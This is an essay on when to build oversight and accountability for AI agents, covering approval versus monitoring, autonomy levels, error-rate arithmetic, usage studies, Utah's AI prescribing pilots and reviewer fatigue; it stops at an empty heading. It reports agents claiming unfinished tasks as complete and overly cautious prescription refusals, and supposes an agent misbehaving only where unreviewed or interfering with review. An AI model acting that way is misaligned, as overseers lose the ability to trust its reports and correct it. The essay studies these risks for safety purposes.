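# When to build oversight and accountability for AI agents as their autonomy grows

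## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to hold someone accountable for them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model takes in the goal, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or can get no further. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), mentions updating a customer database and making a payment as actions an agent might take. An agent can send a wrong payment itself, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

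*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an office vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of the machine and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted but lost money because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but no person had decided to give the console away, and it is not obvious whether the company that made the model, the people who set up the shop, or the staff who bargained with it should have to explain the giveaway.

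### One task, step by step

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop rejects valid discount codes, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The engineer describes the problem and sets the agent's permissions. At every later step, a person can approve the agent's work, watch it or be absent.

| Step | Approval | Monitoring | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the shop's code | The engineer allows access folder by folder | The engineer sees a running list of opened files | The agent reads whatever its permissions reach |
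| It runs the checkout to reproduce the fault | The engineer agrees to each command | A second program blocks commands that look dangerous | Commands run as the agent issues them |
| It rewrites the faulty lines | The engineer accepts or rejects each edit | The engineer follows the edits and can interrupt | Edits pile up unread |
| It tests the repair | The engineer agrees to each test run | The engineer watches the results come in | The agent's own report is the only account of the tests |
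| The repair goes into the live shop | A colleague signs off the release | Staff watch for errors and can restore the old version | Customers find any mistake first |

A team can mix the columns by letting the agent read unsupervised, monitoring its edits, and requiring a person's sign-off before release. That arrangement leaves nobody overseeing the testing step, which matters more than it looks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a live trial in which agents reported tasks complete while the underlying system showed them unfinished.

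Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. Under approval, the process produces nothing without the person's contribution. Under monitoring, the process runs to its end by default, but the person can stop, change or override it. So if a distracted supervisor doesn't respond, an agent that needs approval stops, while a monitored agent carries on. An influential older scale of automation treats this as a small difference in degree, placing "executes if the human approves" one level below "allows a limited time to veto".

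A person can monitor an agent by watching it live, reading its logs at the end of the week, or setting limits before it starts and revising them after seeing how it behaved. Only someone watching live can stop an action as it is going wrong.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has moved from one column of the table to the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, which led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped looking closely at what they approved. In October 2026, the company began to replace that default for many subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

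### Capability, autonomy and the five levels

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, and its autonomy is how much people let it do without their decision or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must check with its user before each action, while a simple calculator that runs unwatched in the background has a great deal. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the reach of the agent's tools. The background calculator cannot browse the web, for example, so it can do little harm even when unwatched.

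They define their five levels by the role left to the user. To hold capability fixed, they imagine one agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. The user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, while the agent offers search terms or summaries and executes nothing without approval. Microsoft Copilot is an example.
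2. The user is a collaborator. The two divide up a plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. OpenAI's web-browsing agent sits here, despite its name, Operator.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and stops to ask which literature to pursue or whether its references are sound. The user can request changes but may have no way to take the controls. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example.
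4. The user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action, such as a login that the user marked in advance. Devin, a software engineering agent from the company Cognition, is an example.
5. The user is an observer. The agent works around every obstacle alone and delivers a finished report. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control. Voyager, a research agent that plays the game Minecraft, is an example.

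The examples date from June 2025, and a product can change level whenever its maker changes a default. The level names can also be misleading, because an approver at level four approves far less than an operator at level one, who has to agree to everything. A higher level doesn't always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level-four agent needs only one easy click to do what a level-five agent does alone, the risks are similar.

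The paper's proposed test for measuring autonomy does not fit well with its own distinction between what an agent can do and what a person permits it to do. An evaluator starts the agent on a task with no help, adds user involvement one level at a time until the agent reaches a set score, and infers the autonomy level from how much help it needed. The result shows how much autonomy the agent could manage, which is closer to its capability than to the autonomy a person has permitted.

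*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) argues against single ladders because they combine properties that vary separately. It grades a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including independence from human intervention and independence from human oversight, which allows 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) profiles. This scheme describes a system better, but a single five-level ladder is probably easier to write into a rule or a contract.

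### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the effort to prevent or stop a harmful action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity in which people with an assigned role monitor a system and intervene when a risk calls for it, with success measured by fewer and milder harms. They need not intervene in the moment. In the paper's hospital examples, a radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, a designer notices over many cases that the system has drifted, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. Baum and Laux would limit the term to monitoring by people who can intervene effectively, which excludes approval alone. Legal writers often use it for both monitoring and approval, and this broader sense is more useful when deciding whether to move from one to the other.

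Accountability comes after an action and involves finding out what happened, answering for it and putting it right. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) traces the practice to ancient Athens, where officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Most of the AI literature borrows a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *No One to Blame* (2026) applies to agents. Under this definition, an actor has an "obligation to explain and to justify his or her conduct" to a forum, such as a court, regulator or employer. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026) holds that accountability exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications.

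Theorists disagree about when an actor must account for its actions. Bovens expects the actor to keep the forum regularly informed. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) compares his view with a rival one, in which the person who delegated the work can demand an account at any time. For an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, Bovens's view means a steady stream of reports, while the rival view means storing logs that somebody opens after a complaint.

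Suppose the repaired checkout charges some customers twice. Finding out what happened means establishing which agent changed which line, and with whose permission. Answering for it means that somebody explains to the customers, and perhaps to a regulator, why nobody read the changes before release. Putting it right means refunds, a corrected page and possibly a penalty. Without logs, whoever gives the explanation has to guess what happened, and unless a forum can compel an explanation, they can choose not to give one.

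An organisation can still be accountable for an AI agent's action after a person has approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent whose human reviewer looked at three hundred proposals a day and approved the freezing of customers' accounts. Under European data protection law, the organisation is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight failed. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", someone positioned to take the blame without the information or authority to prevent the harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes a similar point about prevention: an approval step that people pass routinely provides no oversight.

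### Who might answer

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds that in too many cases an AI system cannot itself be held accountable, because people cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. The usual candidates for accountability are instead the developer that trained the model, the organisation that deploys the agent and the user who gives it the task. Often another company builds the developer's model into the product that the deployer uses.

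The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain this division, and call the result a "many-hands problem". The developer cannot foresee every setting where people will use the model, and the shop knows its checkout but has little insight into the model. The makers of the tools the agent uses fall outside the Act's main categories.

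Baum and colleagues show how to work out who is accountable, using the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. If the leader set careless limits for the agent or never checked what it did, the leader is at fault. If the limits were sound but the system failed to follow them, the provider is accountable. If the leader took every reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, the leader still owes the injured colleague an explanation, though not an admission of blame. More than one party can owe a full account of the same harm, because one party's accountability does not reduce another's.

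The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to that duty to explain where the harm was unforeseeable, because a person cannot answer for reasons they had no opportunity to act on. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that the opportunity came earlier, when the leader could take precautions against that type of harm. His reply justifies the duty to explain, but it does not settle who pays compensation, which Baum and colleagues leave as a separate question. Their scheme covers one person directing agents. It leaves out institutions that act as the principal and groups of interacting agents, where the many-hands problem is worst.

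### Rules before and after harm, and the question of timing

A before-the-fact (*ex ante*) rule applies before any harm has occurred, such as a duty to test an agent or keep its logs. An after-the-fact (*ex post*) rule attaches a consequence to harm, such as compensation or a fine. The AI Act relies heavily on before-the-fact rules. Providers of high-risk systems must check their own compliance before they sell, in most cases with no outside assessor. The Act gives injured people no right to sue, though other EU law may. In practice, the two kinds of rule support each other. To find out why customers paid twice, a court needs logs kept beforehand, and the prospect of a lawsuit is one reason to keep them.

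The question of when to act involves two decisions. Users, employers and product designers decide when to loosen supervision of a given agent, for instance when the engineer can stop reading every edit, and they can often reverse that decision the same day. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies decide, over years, when a society should build the means of accountability, such as logs, agent identifiers and investigators.

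The first decision affects the second because supervision produces knowledge as well as safety. An engineer who reads each edit can later say what the agent did and why it seemed acceptable. Once the engineer stops reading, that knowledge has to come from records, if anyone has arranged to keep them. This shift is already under way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working for longer without a person. How much this matters depends on the stakes, since nobody needs to investigate an agent that sorts holiday photographs. People who want to build early aim to finish before unsupervised work becomes widespread. People who would rather wait can reply that only unsupervised work will show which records an investigator needs. The fact that people still formally approve an agent's work is a poor guide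 to how much time is left, because the reviewer with three hundred proposals a day could hardly explain any of them.

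## Does a more capable agent need less supervision or more?

An engineer usually stops reading an agent's edits because they have been good for weeks. That is reasonable when the error rate is falling, but the engineer then tends to give the agent bigger jobs. The agent takes more actions, works longer on each task, reaches more systems with wider permissions, and produces more than anyone has time to read. A more capable agent makes fewer errors per action, but people have it take more actions and review less of its work, so harm can go up or down depending on which effect is larger.

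### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The expected number of harmful errors that get past review in a day is

**n × p × (1 − r × c)**

where n is the number of actions the agent takes, p is the chance that an action contains a harmful error, r is the share of actions that someone reviews, and c is the share of errors in those reviewed actions that the reviewer catches. The agent makes n × p harmful errors, and review removes a fraction r × c of them.

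Suppose agent A does small jobs and a person checks every action. Agent B is more capable and makes mistakes a tenth as often, but it does a hundred times as much and a person checks one action in twenty.

| | n | p | r | c | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 1% | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Agent B | 2,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 80% | 1.92 |
| Agent B with every action reviewed | 2,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 80% | 0.40 |

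Agent A lets one harmful error through every 25 days, while agent B lets through almost two a day, 48 times as many. Reviewing all of agent B's actions again would mean reading 2,000 a day, and agent B would still let through more harmful errors than agent A. With 5% of its actions reviewed, agent B would need an error rate of about one in 48,000 to match agent A.

But agent B also did a hundred times the work, and its uncaught errors per action are about half as common as agent A's, at roughly one in 1,040 against one in 500. An employer deciding whether to use the agent needs the rate per action or per task, while whoever has to find, explain and repair the errors needs the daily total.

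The assumed 80% catch rate is probably generous. In a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check that has since replaced manual approval for many users blocked 89%. At a 13.6% catch rate, agent A's total rises to 0.17 a day. If an automated check covered all of agent B's actions and caught 89% of its errors, agent B's total would fall to 0.22, close to agent A's even though agent B does a hundred times the work. This comparison is the best argument that a capable agent needs less *human* approval. The argument depends on the check catching an agent's own mistakes as reliably as it caught planted commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to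 production systems themselves.

Among other simplifications, the formula counts every harmful error the same, although a deleted customer database matters more than a thousand misnamed files. This can make agent B look worse than it is. If the 5% of actions that people review carry 90% of the potential harm, review at an 80% catch rate removes 72% of the harm, not 4%. Equal counting can also hide danger, because wider permissions make the worst error more harmful even when errors become no more frequent.

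Errors also come in clusters. An agent that misreads an instruction in the morning may repeat the mistake all day. An agent that makes 700 uncaught errors on one day of the year and none on the others has the same daily average as agent B but would cause a very different kind of incident. A reviewer who samples 5% of the work would almost certainly notice a mistake repeated that often, though perhaps only after most of the damage was done.

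Finally, the formula uses the same p for reviewed and unreviewed work. An agent that acts against its instructions might do so only where nobody reviews its work, or might interfere with the review. In either case, r × c would overstate how much review protects against such an agent.

### What usage data show

The February 2026 study by Anthropic is still one of the few large measurements of how much people let agents do. It used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from the public programming interface that other firms use to build agents on Claude. On that interface, Anthropic could see individual actions but could not join them into sessions. Claude classified the data, for instance judging how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. The data cover one company's models, and nearly half of the actions on the public interface were software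 engineering.

The study's main measure is the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. The study therefore shows autonomy growing among the most ambitious users over a few months, with much less change for everyone else.

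Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions directly in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. The average was about five for people who seemed to be novices at the task and about twelve for experts. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the overall number of actions per human prompt is higher than these averages.

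On the public interface, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring, although the company could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

The share of work that people review is easiest to study in programming, where reviews leave records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its volume of code changes rose under a "2x mandate". The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-made were no less likely than others to get a human reviewer, so the higher volume seems to explain the drop better than special trust in AI code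 does.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agent-written changes in popular projects, though maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased, but the gap between AI and non-AI changes disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. A few very busy accounts may explain much of that gap. Agent B's 5% is an illustration, and a falling r is a risk of rapid growth in output more than a general law.

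### Do users move from approval to monitoring?

Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them as people gain experience.

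The first half of that reading is well supported, but the second half is weaker. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They also set off longer chains of actions, which leaves more to interrupt. Combining the February and June figures gives about one interruption per 100 actions for novices and one per 133 for experts. The comparison is rough, because one study sorted people by number of sessions and the other by apparent expertise, but it is quite possible that interruptions per action have not risen at all. People also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

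Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, and so did developers who knew of security or privacy incidents. The sample was not representative and the developers were describing their own habits, but the result is some evidence against the idea that vigilance rises with autonomy. Careful code review can miss a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password, because these actions may leave no trace in the finished code.

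People seem to pay attention at the start of a task. According to Anthropic's August figures, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting a coding agent's autonomy, includes a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. An interview study cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) distinguishes four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning together, watching in real time and reviewing afterwards. On this evidence, many users who stop approving each action move towards planning and later review at least as much as towards live monitoring. That is sensible for code that someone can test before release, but it offers little protection against an action that does its damage in the middle of the task.

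### Could agents be given more autonomy than they have?

Anthropic also concluded from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It reasoned that because turn lengths rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, existing models must already have been capable of more autonomy. It also reported that among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Finally, it cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes.

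The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest of these, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the elapsed time for a much faster machine. A 50% success rate may also be good enough for an engineer who checks the result, but it would be a poor basis for letting the agent work unchecked. All three observations concern how much work an agent can finish, not p, the chance of a harmful error, and an agent can complete its task while deleting something along the way.

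Anthropic's August data come closer to measuring harm. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap. The result supports replacing routine manual approval with a better check, but not removing the check.

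A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Users were closing whatever overhang existed in February through their own settings, without any common test of whether the change was justified. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, so two engineers may supervise the same risky task quite differently because one is more relaxed about agents.

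The developers in that survey said they would grant agents more autonomy if they were reliable, but more than half of their responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Staged autonomy can turn these requests into a procedure in which someone decides in advance what the agent may do, what track record it must build, and how much to reduce supervision once it has done so.

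### Staged autonomy in Utah

In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a deliberately narrow system. It treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, prescribes creams and gels but no oral drugs, and chooses from pre-approved treatment pathways. Nolla Health says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

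The state's own account, in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs from the company's in several details.

| Stage | As the company describes it | As the state describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| 2 | For 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly, after the fact |
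| 3 | Physicians review a sample each week | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The state's conditions for advancing a pilot matter more than the patient counts. A pilot can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. The system must also have missed no "hard stop", a rule that automatically blocks certain patients, such as anyone who is pregnant. Supervision can also tighten again. A severe adverse event pauses the autonomous pathway and returns every prescription to a physician, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

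The formula shows how much trust the last stage requires. If physicians catch 80% of the errors they review, full review lets 20% of errors through, while a 10% audit lets 92% through, or 4.6 times as many per prescription. Also, by the time a review after the fact catches an error, the patient may have started the treatment, which is more tolerable for an acne cream than for a heart drug.

Utah settled who would answer for mistakes before it loosened supervision. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, the company must carry malpractice insurance, and patients keep their usual right to sue. But by the third stage, the named physician may never have seen most of the prescriptions, which is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Elish warned about. The insurance requirement helps injured patients more than the physician.

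An earlier Utah pilot offers some evidence that such gates can hold. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, and it too started with a physician authorising every request. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. Seven months in, the system was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state also made the gate stricter by requiring Doctronic to fill 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before advancing, instead of 250 in total. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot after it had gone live, called in April for its immediate suspension.

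Doctronic's early results also show how hard an agreement rate can be to interpret. Its physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. When a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, the share that at least one of them found appropriate rose to 97%. A second opinion used in this way can only raise the figure. The company's own physicians supplied the data, although the state has started an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the system had reached the level of ordinary medical judgement and that perfect agreement is not a realistic target. The required agreement rates also vary. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a third company, Legion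 Health, that must exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests and then 99% over the next 1,000.

### What 500 clean cases can prove

Suppose the acne system treats 500 patients, physicians review every case, and nobody finds a harmful error. This is good evidence that harmful errors are uncommon. If the system harmed one patient in a hundred, the chance of 500 cases without a harmful error would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

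A record of 500 cases without harm is almost no evidence about whether a system causes rare harms. If the system harmed one patient in 10,000, it would still have about a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of producing that record, and a perfectly safe system would produce it every time. Under the statistical "rule of three", after N cases with no harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. For 500 cases that limit is 0.6%, or one in 167. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and if physicians audit only a tenth of prescriptions, the system would have to issue about 300,000 to supply them. At one harm in 10,000, a system that treated a million people would harm about a hundred of them.

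These limits assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they catch 80%, the 500 cases count as about 400, and the limit rises to 0.75%. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be 4.4%. Physicians reading a short list of acne prescriptions should catch far more errors than programmers clicking through prompts, but a clean record still can't rule out errors that the reviewers missed.

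A record also covers only a particular version of a system, used on a particular mix of cases. Doctronic's physicians judged that 31% of the system's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well benefit patients, but the added renewals would be ones the earlier version had declined, so the earlier record would contain no evidence of how they turn out. The same problem arises whenever a developer replaces the model inside an agent, which for coding agents happens several times a year.

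Evaluators can learn about rare harms without waiting for them to happen. They can grade disagreements by how much harm each could have caused, as Doctronic did, or attack the system on purpose. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, even though months of ordinary use had led to no reported serious incidents. In the acne pilot, though, the main protection against a rare disaster is the short list of mild drugs, which limits how much harm any single error can do. A coding agent with a command line and access to live systems has no such limit. After it completes 500 tasks without a problem, its owner has good reason to expect the next one to go well but still knows very little about how bad a rare failure would be.

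## Can people still supervise agents well as the agents do more?

In the comparison of agents A and B, the human reviewer had the same catch rate whether the agent took 20 actions a day or 2,000. In practice the rate probably falls as the agent does more. People tire of reading requests that are nearly always fine, and they lose touch with work they no longer do themselves. Researchers knew about both problems from factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed.

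### The irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants where engineers had automated whatever they knew how to automate and left a human operator to watch the computer and take over when it failed. This arrangement removes what the operator needs for taking over. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has monitored a plant for years may handle it like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes early to find out, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary running did, because it usually means that something unusual has gone wrong.

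Operators are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Even an alert operator has trouble checking a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than a person. AI has made this problem worse. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), human experts answer about 65% of the questions correctly on a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model scores about 94%. An expert who would have got a question wrong can't check the model's answer just by working it out. But supervisors of agents often have an easier judgement to make, which is whether anyone authorised the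 action. For example, an engineer who couldn't have written the agent's repair still knows whether anyone asked it to delete the customer database.

Agents are also usually easier to pause than Bainbridge's plants. The hardest cases in the paper are processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. A coding agent can usually wait while an engineer works out what it has done, so losing track of it often causes only a delay. Pausing doesn't help, though, once the agent has sent a payment or published a password.

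### Automation bias, lost awareness and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

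The suggestions in that experiment were simulated, and the effect may be smaller in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with practising physicians, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying, but weaker evidence on whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, because the trial compared their notes as a whole. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so the problem may well be worse with agents.

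Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of the system they are supposed to control. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system's help, then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness, which is an argument for leaving the supervisor some of the work.

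Approval fatigue seems to build up within a single session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so their low overall catch rate may understate how well engineers would protect their own systems. The decline is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

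Users' own accounts fit this pattern. Of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most were selective, and 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Being selective is sensible if people review requests closely when the stakes are high. But in a survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

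### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts, and secondary accounts quote one or the other. The 93% figure appears in Anthropic's engineering post on how it built auto mode, the automated check that replaces most prompts. It dates from around the feature's launch on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's 7 August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default.

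The share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3%, but this doesn't show that users became more careless. Anthropic doesn't say which users or what period either figure covers, and the mix of prompts was changing. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands through without asking, and others had switched to auto mode.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that review has failed, though commentators have treated it as proof. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, for example, concludes from the 93% figure that the human in the loop is not working as a meaningful safeguard. That may be true, but good and bad reviewers can have the same approval rate. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the bad ones. If only one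 request in 1,000 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%.

Anthropic's automated check outperformed the users, but it would look more careless than they did if judged by its approval rate alone. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's staff, it blocked 0.4% and approved about 99.6%.

Planted errors are much better evidence, because the experimenter knows which requests reviewers should refuse. An employer could also check whether reviewers spend longer on complicated requests. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its commands, which shows that they can push back, although they may reject a plan over taste and a command only when it looks dangerous.

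### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents makes people worse at supervising them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They start from the premise that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing beforehand is not enough and someone must supervise the agent while it runs. Current products give this job to the user, who is also trying to get other work done. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on the agent gives the user less practice in the judgement that supervision requires.

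The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop but does not measure it. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later supervision worse.

The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from outside agent supervision. In a study the paper cites, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share of examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres might explain some of the drop, but it did measure performance on real patients. Another cited study, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they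 wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those using ChatGPT than in those using a search engine or no tool. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, because reduced connectivity while using ChatGPT does not necessarily mean that people have lost any ability.

The evidence from agents is mainly about attention and workload. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and passing tests as a sign that its code was correct. If developers rely on plans this way, reviewing a plan carefully protects them only when the agent follows it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload but also that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

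People who supervise agents seem to get tired and inattentive, which a break or an automated check could relieve. Based on medicine and aviation, it is reasonable to guess that they also lose the underlying skill, which would take much longer to rebuild. But none of these studies followed agent supervisors long enough to find out.

#### The proposed remedies

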